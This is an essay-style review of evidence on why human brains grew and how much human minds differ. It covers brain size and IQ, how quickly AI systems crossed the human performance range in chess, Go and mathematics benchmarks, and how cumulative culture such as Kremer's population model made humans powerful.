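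Such a demanding list could explain why many animals copy one another but only humans have accumulated a large store of knowledge. The model also reproduces some patterns among living species. Among its social learners, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. It does worse on the link between brain size and the length of the juvenile period. That correlation is 0.61 in real primates, but in the model it is only 0.17 for social learners and roughly zero for species that copy a moderate amount, the category in which the researchers put chimpanzees. The comparison is rough, since the model represents youth only as a second chance to learn. A larger problem is that the model assumes bigger brains hold more useful knowledge, so it can show only that culture could have driven the growth of the brain.

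### Food or company

The cultural brain hypothesis doesn't specify what the knowledge was about. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that the hypothesis works for any skill that is mentally demanding, spreads by accurate copying and helps its owner to reproduce. Other accounts are more specific. On the ecological account, brains grew because food was hard to find and process; fruit, for example, is harder to find than leaves. On the social account, they grew because animals that live in groups have to keep track of allies, rivals and cheats.

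Comparisons between species favour ecological over social explanations of brain size overall. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found consistent links between primate brain size and ecological factors, particularly diet, and some evidence of a link with sociality. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* reports that the distance a species travels each day predicts whole-brain size much better than population density does, although the two matter about equally for one region at the front of the brain. A study of octopuses and their relatives reached the conclusion in its title, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*.

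But the social account still has defenders. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* argues that monkeys and apes evolved brains larger than their bodies required, in steps that match increasingly demanding social skills. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* calls the support for ecological explanations in human evolution relatively weak. *Whatever you want* concludes that results in this field are usually inconsistent. Even a firm correlation between fruit-eating and brain size would be ambiguous, because fruit-eating might require a larger brain, or a brain that grew for some other reason might require richer food.

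González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, add that human brain growth happened only once, so comparisons with other species may not reveal its cause. They propose simulating it instead. In their model, a female's brain learns skills, the skills bring in energy, and the energy feeds the growth of her brain, body and ovaries. She may face a challenge alone, with a partner or against others. The model comes closest to modern human brain and body sizes when 60 per cent of the challenges are ecological, 30 per cent are cooperative and 10 per cent involve competition between groups. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model because each partner can rely on the other's skills.

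The researchers chose those percentages because they gave the right adult sizes, so matching those sizes doesn't test the percentages. The timing is a better test. The model's *Homo sapiens* takes roughly as long to evolve as the fossils suggest, but its Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early.

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) concludes from the same model that selection never favoured large brains directly. It favoured fertility, and larger brains came with it because of how the body develops, provided that the environment was challenging and culture seemed to be accumulating. But the model assumes that everyone has the same chance of survival, however clever they are, which removes one of the main ways selection could have favoured brains directly.

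### Wiring, noise and heat

Larger brains also run into physical problems. A neuron sends signals to other cells along a fibre called an axon. Axons are longer in a larger brain, so signals take longer to arrive unless the axons are also thicker. Balasubramanian explains in Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster.

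By those figures, an axon must be four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast. If a brain were twice as long, wide and high, an axon crossing it would have to be twice as long and four times as wide to avoid extra delay, and would use eight times as much energy. The brain's volume would also be eight times as large. The energy each long axon needs would therefore rise in proportion to the brain's volume, and the larger brain would also have more neurons to connect.

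In larger animal brains, axons don't thicken enough to prevent delays, and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Even so, white matter, which consists of axons, takes up a larger share of the brain. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks that large brains have more specialised areas mainly because this saves wiring, and that the extra areas are not a sign of greater intelligence.

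Smaller neurons would shorten the wires, and primates already benefit from small neurons. But neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny protein gates that random thermal motion can open. A thick axon has so many channels that a few accidental openings make no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin calculates that axons become too noisy to be useful at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

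Heat is probably a milder constraint. Almost all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat, and a brain with twice the volume and the same shape would have only 59 per cent more surface through which to lose it. But blood carries much of the heat away, and elephants manage with brains three times as heavy as ours, although their neurons are less densely packed.

Balasubramanian bases his case for diminishing returns from larger brains on these energy and wiring demands. Laughlin agrees, and doubts that there is any hard limit comparable to the speed of light. Their case is strong on how much energy and wiring extra neurons need, but weaker on what those neurons add, because nobody has measured how much more intelligent a larger brain of our design would be. It also applies to living tissue, whereas machines have different wiring and energy needs.

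### How the growth ended

The fossil record shows long pauses as well as growth. Ben‐Dor and Barkai cite an analysis of 233 skulls that found two periods of increase and two of little change. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that most of the growth happened within species and was faster in more recent ones. Brains did not grow in every branch, however. Mahon notes that *Homo naledi*, a relative that lived in southern Africa at the same time as the Neanderthals, had a brain of only 465 to 610 cubic centimetres.

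Neanderthal brains grew until late in their history. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give an average of 1,241 cubic centimetres for early Neanderthals from about 400,000 years ago, and 1,600 to 1,700 for several individuals from the past 100,000 years. In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) give an average of 1,459 for 14 later Neanderthal skulls. For *Homo sapiens* between 300,000 and 11,700 years ago, 136 skulls averaged 1,458, with no trend up or down. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives higher averages for smaller groups: 1,499 for 29 *Homo sapiens* from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and 1,567 for ten mostly late Neanderthals. With either set of figures, our own species shows no sustained growth over its whole history.

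Researchers disagree about whether our brains have since become smaller. In 2021, DeSilva and three colleagues analysed 987 skulls and concluded that a decline began about 3,000 years ago. In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* (2022), Villmoare and Grabowski objected that more than half of the skulls came from the past century, and only 23 from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they replaced the individual skulls with an average for each century, the decline disappeared. They concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

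DeSilva and colleagues replied that this method gives a single ancient skull as much weight as hundreds of modern ones. They revised their data and compared people from before the end of the last ice age with people today. The modern average was 1,304 cubic centimetres, about 150 below the earlier average. Other large collections of modern skulls and brains have a combined average of 1,345, which would still mean a drop of about 8 per cent. Those collections contain too many European men, who tend to have large bodies and brains, so they should make any decline look smaller than it was.

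A decline since the ice age therefore looks likely, but the date of 3,000 years ago is based on very few skulls. Smaller bodies may explain part of the decline, although *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that brains shrank by more than this would explain. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people in larger societies could rely on what others knew, so each person needed a smaller brain. That would be a problem for the simple social account, which predicts that larger groups need larger brains. The decline would also mean that farming, cities and writing arrived while brains were shrinking, which supports premise 6, that knowledge can accumulate without brains growing.

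### Did more brain stop helping?

Selection stops enlarging a brain when another gram would lose the animal as many offspring as it gains. If human ancestors' brains stopped growing at this balance, more brain tissue would still have brought some benefit, but its harms would have cancelled that benefit out. Brains can also shrink for reasons unrelated to any upper limit on their size. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists decreases in birds, bats and hippopotamuses, some of them probably because the animals' needs had changed.

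This reasoning has two weaknesses. If González-Forero is right that selection never acted directly on brain size, we can learn little about the value of a larger brain from the size at which growth stopped. And even if selection balanced the benefits of a larger brain against its drawbacks, we know only that the next gram would have helped a little. The gains might have continued for another kilogram or run out after fifty grams.

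Shulman tries to estimate the effects of a larger brain from differences between living people. Brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.25 to 0.3, and people's brains typically differ from the average size by about 10 per cent, which is one standard deviation. He treats a doubling of the brain as an increase of about eight standard deviations, which at a correlation of 0.25 would raise ability by two standard deviations. That is roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top 2 or 3 per cent. Doubling the brain would also raise the body's energy needs by about a fifth, which Shulman considers a poor trade for a hunter-gatherer.

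The calculation assumes that size causes the difference in ability and that the same relationship holds far beyond the range of living people. We can check the second assumption by running the calculation backwards. A chimpanzee's brain is about 70 per cent smaller than ours, or seven standard deviations, so the same method would place chimpanzees less than two standard deviations below the average person in intelligence. Many people score that low on intelligence tests, and they can talk, cook and use money. Either brain growth improved our ancestors' abilities far more than differences in brain size affect ability among people today, or much of the difference between us and chimpanzees comes from something other than size.

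## How much do human minds differ, and how quickly have machines crossed the human range?

Shulman's estimate of the benefit of a larger brain starts from differences between living people, as do some forecasts about AI. In those forecasts, a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range should soon pass the top if the least and most able people are close together on the full scale of possible minds. Both arguments depend on how far apart human minds are, which intelligence tests cannot measure.

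### What an IQ score measures

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904, and John Carroll later found the same pattern in more than 400 studies, but nobody knows why the scores go together. One statistical factor, called g or general intelligence, accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences between people's scores on a varied set of tests (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory, from skill at the particular test and from luck on the day.

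The scores are stable and predict things people care about. A score at age 11 correlates at 0.6 to 0.7 with the same person's score at about 80, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Scores at 11 also correlate with school examination results at 16, at up to 0.8 in some studies.

An IQ score only gives a person's position within a population. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average and higher than about 98 per cent of people's scores. It doesn't mean 30 per cent more intelligence, just as finishing positions in a race don't tell you whether the winner and the hundredth runner were ten seconds apart or an hour. If everyone became twice as good at solving problems, test makers would reset the average to 100, as they did when scores rose over the twentieth century. So we can't use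 IQ scores to tell whether the distance from 70 to 130 is large or small compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to a person.

### Brain volume and test scores

The first brain-scan study of healthy men found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ. Later studies mostly found a weaker correlation. A meta-analysis of more than 8,000 people estimated it at 0.24, and a reanalysis restricted to healthy adults estimated it at 0.31.

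*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used one large British sample instead of combining many small studies. The sample included 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had a brain scan and had taken at least one of four short tests: completing patterns, matching symbols to digits, solving word and number problems, and joining numbers and letters in order. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and general intelligence (g). Everyone in the sample had white European ancestry, so the figure may differ in other populations.

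Researchers can get different estimates of the correlation between brain volume and IQ from the same literature by choosing different studies or methods. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, therefore analyzed data from more than 26,000 people in many reasonable ways. Their main estimate was 0.24. The most extreme choices gave 0.10 and 0.37, but three-quarters of the results were no higher than 0.26. They also found that estimates had fallen over the years, and that selective reporting had probably inflated them somewhat.

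The relationship is therefore real but modest. At a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variance in scores, and someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected IQ 3.6 points above average.

### Does a larger brain cause a higher score?

Brain size and intelligence scores might be correlated partly because some families provide both a better diet, which increases brain size, and better schooling, which raises scores. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they usually share a home. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. The within-family correlation was 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people. In another sample of 2,698, the correlation between head circumference and scores was 0.19. Some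 earlier sibling studies had found no such tendency, but each had fewer than 100 people. Both new correlations are lower than the one in the general population, so differences between families may explain part of the overall link.

Comparing siblings also helps rule out the possibility that brain size and intelligence are correlated only because of how people choose partners. If clever people tended to have children with large-headed people, their descendants would inherit genes for both traits even if neither trait affected the other. But each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so this wouldn't make the larger-brained sibling the cleverer one.

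Genetic studies provide another test. If larger brains raise intelligence, then variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores. Variants that raise test scores needn't enlarge the brain, since they might improve synapses instead. Lee and Morris (2025) report this asymmetry. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to a larger brain were also linked to higher intelligence, but only 151 of 243 variants linked to higher intelligence were linked to a larger brain.

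Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, though the pattern has weakened as larger studies have identified more variants. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions, which would fit Herculano-Houzel's emphasis on neuron counts. Causation may also run the other way. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* uses genetic variants as a natural experiment and reports that cognitive ability affects brain size from early childhood. Deary and colleagues advise caution with this method, because parents' genes also shape the home a child grows up in.

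Even if the whole link between brain size and intelligence is causal, size explains little of why people differ in intelligence. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* gives a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence, so about 6 per cent of the genetic variance in intelligence is shared with brain volume. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman suggests that the other causes include harmful mutations and differences in curiosity, attention, the length of childhood and the motivation to follow a long chain of thought.

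### The value of a doubled brain

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shulman estimates that doubling the size of the brain would add about two standard deviations of ability. He counts the doubling as eight standard deviations of brain size, but by his own figure of 10 per cent for one standard deviation, it should be ten. Cox and colleagues report an average volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres and a standard deviation of 111, so a doubling in their sample would be 10.5 standard deviations. The table repeats the calculation with these figures, and also with the correlation between siblings.

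| Size of a doubling | Correlation | Gain in ability | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 standard deviations (Shulman's count) | 0.25 | 2.0 standard deviations | 30 |
| 10 (from his figure of 10 per cent) | 0.25 | 2.5 | 38 |
| 10.5 (UK Biobank) | 0.276 | 2.9 | 44 |
| 10.5, with the sibling correlation | 0.18 | 1.9 | 28 |

The slip makes little difference, since every version gives a gain of about two or three standard deviations. The extrapolation is the main problem. Cox and colleagues excluded anyone more than four standard deviations from the average, so their data include nobody close to ten. The trend may not hold that far out, just as taller people tend to be better at basketball but a person twice the normal height would have trouble walking.

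The link between brain size and intelligence can fail even within the normal range. Men's brains are on average about 1.4 standard deviations larger than women's. Based on the UK Biobank correlation, men should score about 6 IQ points higher, yet studies find little or no difference in average intelligence. Deary and colleagues think other features of the brain probably compensate for size.

The estimate could also be too low. If volume is only a rough guide to the number of neurons, doubling the neurons might bring a larger gain than the table suggests. Errors in the intelligence tests also weaken the measured correlation, and Shulman puts the corrected value at 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.4, a doubling would add more than four standard deviations.

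Researchers disagree about what the correlation implies for evolution. Lee and colleagues say their results give reason to take seriously the idea that human brains grew because selection favoured intelligence. According to Neuroscience News' *Bigger Brains Don’t Mean Higher IQ*, the team that conducted the meta-analysis of 8,000 people found an evolutionary interpretation tempting but argued that brain size can't stand in for differences in intelligence, even between people.

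The calculation gives only a rank among humans, so it doesn't show what a mind beyond the human range could do. A gain of 2.9 standard deviations would move an average person to the top one in about 500, a position that many people with brains of ordinary size already hold.

### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the "village idiot" are almost at the same point on the scale of intelligence, while a mouse and a chimpanzee are far apart. He thinks people tend to picture the two gaps as about equal because they compare themselves only with other people. All healthy people have the same brain areas and similar numbers of neurons, and evolution took far longer to get from a mouse-like ancestor to an ape than to produce the differences between people.

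Scott Alexander describes the consequence for AI in the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, people who picture the usual scale would expect it to match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If Yudkowsky is right, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

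*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks at what people achieve instead of how their brains are built. It cites a 1957 finding that the best scientists in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. These people had already chosen science or mathematics, so the range in the whole population must be wider.

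However, small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. Suppose a discovery takes eight steps and one scientist is a third better than another at each. If these advantages multiply, the better scientist will be ten times as productive. So Yudkowsky could be right that the two brains are very similar, and AI Impacts could also be right that their results differ greatly.

Chess allows a more exact comparison, because the Elo rating system puts beginners, champions and computers on one scale. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a human range from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest rating on record. That gap implies odds of about 160,000 to one under the Elo formula. But most champions were once beginners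 with much the same brains, so practice accounts for much of this range, and the range is weak evidence of how much human brains differ.

### Broken rocket cars

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the inference that similar brains are similarly hard to design. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects that inference. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slowest may just have a broken fuel tank, which could be repaired in an afternoon because nearly all the design work has already been done. A car built from scratch that is just as slow might need another two centuries of engineering to match the fastest.

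The harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed could have the same effect on brains. How much people vary would then depend on how often mutations occur, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection acts against them. We can't infer from this how hard it would be to design a better brain. Grace gives the extreme example of a dead brain, which can look very similar to a living one. Computers have long been more capable than a dead human, but nobody concluded from this that they were about to overtake living people.

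This is a strong objection to predicting that machines will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. It doesn't show that the crossing will be slow, because the same variation would exist whether intelligence was easy or hard to improve.

Alexander accepts that mutations cause variation, but he is still puzzled that computers spent so long between the average chess player and the champion if a mouse is much further from an average person in intelligence than that person is from Einstein. One explanation he considers is that brains are poorly suited to chess, so a weak player may be using very little of the brain's real power. He compares the player to a child whose powerful computer can run only the game Minecraft, and who has to build a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. But Alexander points out that driving relies on skills much closer to those we evolved for,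 and when he wrote, self-driving cars had also been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another possibility is that a machine whose overall performance is in the human range is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. A self-driving car may have perfect reflexes but be confused by ice. Alexander agrees that this happens, but is surprised that the average so often falls between a bad human performance and a good one.

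He also considers whether the human range could be immense. On a scale for all animals, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady pace, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need another 45 to reach Einstein. He notes that this would be good news for anyone who fears a sudden jump. The unwelcome implication is that intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design is in place, if evolution went from 20 to 200 in a few million years. In the Slate Star Codex post, he compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

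Alexander's numbers are invented, and no measurement can currently replace them. Human brains differ little in anatomy, though what people achieve often varies widely. A forecast of AI depends on how much engineering is needed to cross the human range, which we can't work out from either the anatomy or the achievements.

### Could genes produce people far beyond the present range?

If some of the variation in human intelligence comes from harmful mutations, even the ablest people carry a few, and a person without any might surpass everyone who has ever lived. Modern genetics supports a broader version of this argument, because nobody has ever inherited the favourable version of every genetic variant that affects intelligence. In 2018, three overlapping studies, each of more than 200,000 people, found between 148 and 205 regions of DNA linked to intelligence. Deary and colleagues conclude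 that very many variants contribute and that each has a tiny effect.

According to Alexander, the physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that combining the gene variants that raise intelligence could produce people "a hundred standard deviations above average". Alexander gives this as an IQ of about 1,000, but at 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600.

Coin tosses show how a figure like this arises. Suppose a person's genes are set by 10,000 tosses, and each head adds the same small amount to ability. The average person gets 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is 50. A person with 10,000 heads would therefore be 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 standard deviations above average. The chance of that happening naturally is one in 2<sup>10,000</sup>, so we wouldn't expect to have seen such a person even if one were possible.

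The result depends heavily on how common the favourable versions are. If each unfavourable version is a rare mutation that turns up in 1 per cent of tosses, the average person already has 9,900 heads. The standard deviation is about 10, so a perfect score is only 10 standard deviations above average. The more human differences come from rare mutations, the less room there is to improve by removing them. Similarly, in Grace's rocket car example, a repaired car goes only as fast as its design allows.

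Shulman and Bostrom apply this reasoning to embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation choose between embryos by their predicted scores, and to repeated selection over several generations. Existing predictions would bring only a small gain. The best genetic score that Deary and colleagues mention predicts 10.6 per cent of the variance in intelligence. Genetic variance between siblings is about half that between unrelated people, and Lee and Morris report that the scores' effects within families are about 80 per cent as large as they first appear. On these figures, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise expected IQ by about 4 points compared with choosing one at random.

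A much larger gain would require the small effects to keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever existed. Deary and colleagues say that interactions between genes probably contribute little to present differences in intelligence. But an interaction that hardly matters among ordinary people could matter a great deal in somebody with thousands of unusual combinations. Selecting for intelligence could also change other traits. Most of the known genetic links between higher scores and other traits are with better health and longer life, but there are also slight positive links with autism and anorexia.

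Some of the measured effects may come from the home, which parents' genes influence, rather than from the child's own genes. In one study, a genetic score for education predicted twice as much of the variance in people raised by their biological parents as in adopted people. Alexander himself compares Hsu's figure to a food supplement that makes people grow five light years tall. The brain's energy and wiring demands would also impose limits.

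These objections are strong against a gain of a hundred standard deviations, but much weaker against a gain of a few. The best combination of genes so far is unlikely to be the best possible one. The genetic argument therefore gives moderate support to premise 5, that nothing caps minds at the human level. It offers little help to people building machines, because they have no list of small faults to correct.

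### How long machines took

The history of AI is a more direct measure of the engineering effort. According to AI Impacts, chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to beating the best players, gaining an average of about 42 Elo points a year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range, ending in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* reports that draughts programs took about 38 years, ending in 1994.

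Machines progressed faster on other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs for the computer game StarCraft took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level. On ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of it. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

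| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best human | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner | Better than the best human | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner | Better than the best human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5 per cent | 97.6 per cent (revised version) | 14 months |

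The times in the table don't all cover the same part of the human range. Most people would score nothing on Tier 4, so a model that solved 5 per cent of it was already well above the average person. A fair comparison with chess would start several years earlier, when language models were learning school arithmetic. Go programs also crossed the last part of the range quickly. As Alexander recounts, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

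A crossing time also depends on both the width of the human range and the speed of progress. If chess programs had gained 420 Elo points a year instead of 42, they would have crossed the human range in about five years, even though the range would have been just as wide. Progress depends partly on money and hardware. Shulman notes that DeepMind, the company behind the program that beat Lee, spent vastly more on Go than earlier developers had. Since spending on AI has risen enormously, the shorter crossing times of recent years don't show that the distance between people is small.

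They show that crossing the human range need not take decades, as it did in board games. But none of these crossings was as fast as the one-day crossing in Alexander's illustration of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky could reply that his claim is about general intelligence, while every entry in the table is a single task. AI Impacts accepts that general intelligence may behave differently, and that board games, which make up most of its older evidence, may be unusual. It also says that past crossing times would be less informative if AI began to improve itself, because progress might then be much faster.

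## Did larger brains or accumulated culture make humans powerful?

Human brains reached about their present size long before people farmed, wrote or did science. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that people with modern anatomy appeared 200,000 years ago, but settled farming, metalworking, writing and cities all came within the last 10,000 years. Even if the brain became fully modern only 40,000 years ago, as one controversial view holds, people with such brains would have spent three-quarters of their history as hunter-gatherers.

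So brain size can't explain when technology took off. Climate explains some of the timing, since farming began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. But the climate has been fairly steady since then, while technology has advanced faster and faster. The leading explanation for the acceleration is that knowledge was building up.

### What individuals can't work out

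In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2023) attributes human success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. In line with the cultural brain hypothesis, he also argues that cumulative culture drove the growth of the brain.

He illustrates this with explorers who lacked the right knowledge. In 1854, Isaac Strain's party of 27 Americans set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna people. They were experienced outdoorsmen, but they soon ran out of food. After their fish hook broke, they couldn't make hooks, spears or canoes that worked. They ate poisonous plants and a toxic toad, and then lived on palm nuts whose acid damaged their teeth. When the party split up, the groups tried to signal with gunshots, which don't carry well through forest.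 The Cuna used drums, whose low notes carry farther. Six men died before a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides and canoes.

The Cuna had lived well in the same forest for centuries, with brains no better than those of Strain's men, so the difference between the two groups was cultural. The story is weaker evidence about the difference between people and other animals. Henrich thinks that humans without the right culture would lose a survival contest there even to monkeys from another region, but nobody has tested this. Strain's men also had only weeks to learn, and expeditions that cope are less likely to become famous.

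People often depend on knowledge that they don't understand. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and prevents a disease called pellagra. Cooks who used the ash told interviewers that it was just their custom and wasn't necessary. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats another of Henrich's examples, bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but harmful amounts of cyanide can remain after the bitter taste is gone. A cook who relied on her own judgement might therefore skip the last steps and slowly poison her family, which she would avoid by copying her mother's method.

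### Apes and small children

If humans are mainly better at learning from others, small children should beat apes at social tasks but not physical ones, whereas if humans are more intelligent in general, children should do better at both. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a reward as it moved between hiding places, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing finger and working out what someone was trying to do.

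| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

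The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. On one physical task, using a stick to reach a reward, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 per cent of the children. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children later use these skills to learn the rest of their culture's knowledge.

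About two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from a single task, learning by watching, which had only three trials. The children also did better at some physical tasks that required inferring a hidden cause, such as working out from a noise where the reward was. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability could therefore be a general understanding of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

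The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched them at a quarter of their age. Someone who believes humans have a general advantage could say that the researchers tested the children before that advantage had fully developed.

The tests may also be too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of the apes. A chimpanzee's brain is about three times the size of a baboon's. If the two animals score about the same despite that difference, a tie between chimpanzees and children on the physical tasks is weak evidence that they are equally intelligent. The large gap between chimpanzees and children in learning by watching is harder to dismiss.

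### The collective brain

A population whose members learn from one another can solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Henrich calls such a population a collective brain, a connected group that creates, stores and recombines ideas. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares inventors to neurons, because an innovation doesn't depend on one particular person, just as a thought doesn't depend on one particular cell. How well a collective brain works depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately they copy, and how varied their ideas are.

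Simultaneous inventions support the view that accumulated culture made humans powerful. Calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each had more than one independent discoverer, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation. People can also invent things before they understand them. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, then used the theory to improve them. But somebody still has to be able to combine the ideas in circulation. Of the many people who knew the mathematics of the 1660s, only Newton and Leibniz are generally credited with inventing calculus.

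Chimpanzees have a little of this ability. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which several animals' separate explorations combined to produce a new technique, which others learned by watching. Such discoveries seem to be rare, and apes don't build them into anything like human technology.

If a collective brain works better when it has more members, technology should advance faster in larger populations. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into a simple model. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. So technology improves at a rate of g × p, where p is the population and g is research productivity per person. The model also assumes that, for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than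 richer ones. Together these assumptions give:

growth rate of population = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

Here 1 − α is the share of output that comes from land, which Kremer puts at about a third. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the population. A population ten times as large grows at ten times the percentage rate, which makes growth much faster than exponential.

Kremer's historical estimates roughly fit this. Between the year 1 and 1900, the population rose from about 170 million to 1,625 million, or about tenfold, while its annual growth rate rose from 0.056 to 0.83 per cent, or about 15-fold. The pattern broke down in the later twentieth century, when richer people began to have fewer children. The early population figures are educated guesses, and something other than population could have made technology accelerate.

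Kremer therefore looked for populations that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have had the most advanced technology when contact resumed around 1500, and the smallest the least. Kremer found that the Old World was indeed ahead, followed by the Americas with their farming, cities and calendars. Mainland Australia came third, and Tasmania, which lacked several mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, came last.

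| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so this order had a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck. That is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals suitable for farming, any of which could have produced the same ranking. Kremer set the model to match the Old World, and its prediction for the Americas was then more than six times too low. Still, the model shows how the pace of invention could rise enormously while brains stayed the same size or even shrank.

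But more people do not guarantee endless progress. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) simulates societies in which one string of ones and zeros represents technology and another represents the problems people want to solve. The closer the match, the more resources a society has for making further changes. If the strings are equally long and only half their digits match, it has none. Most societies ran out of resources and stopped changing. Endless growth was rare, and required technology and problems to keep changing in response to each other. The model is very abstract, but it makes 190,000 years of slow progress look less surprising.

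### Did Tasmania lose its technology?

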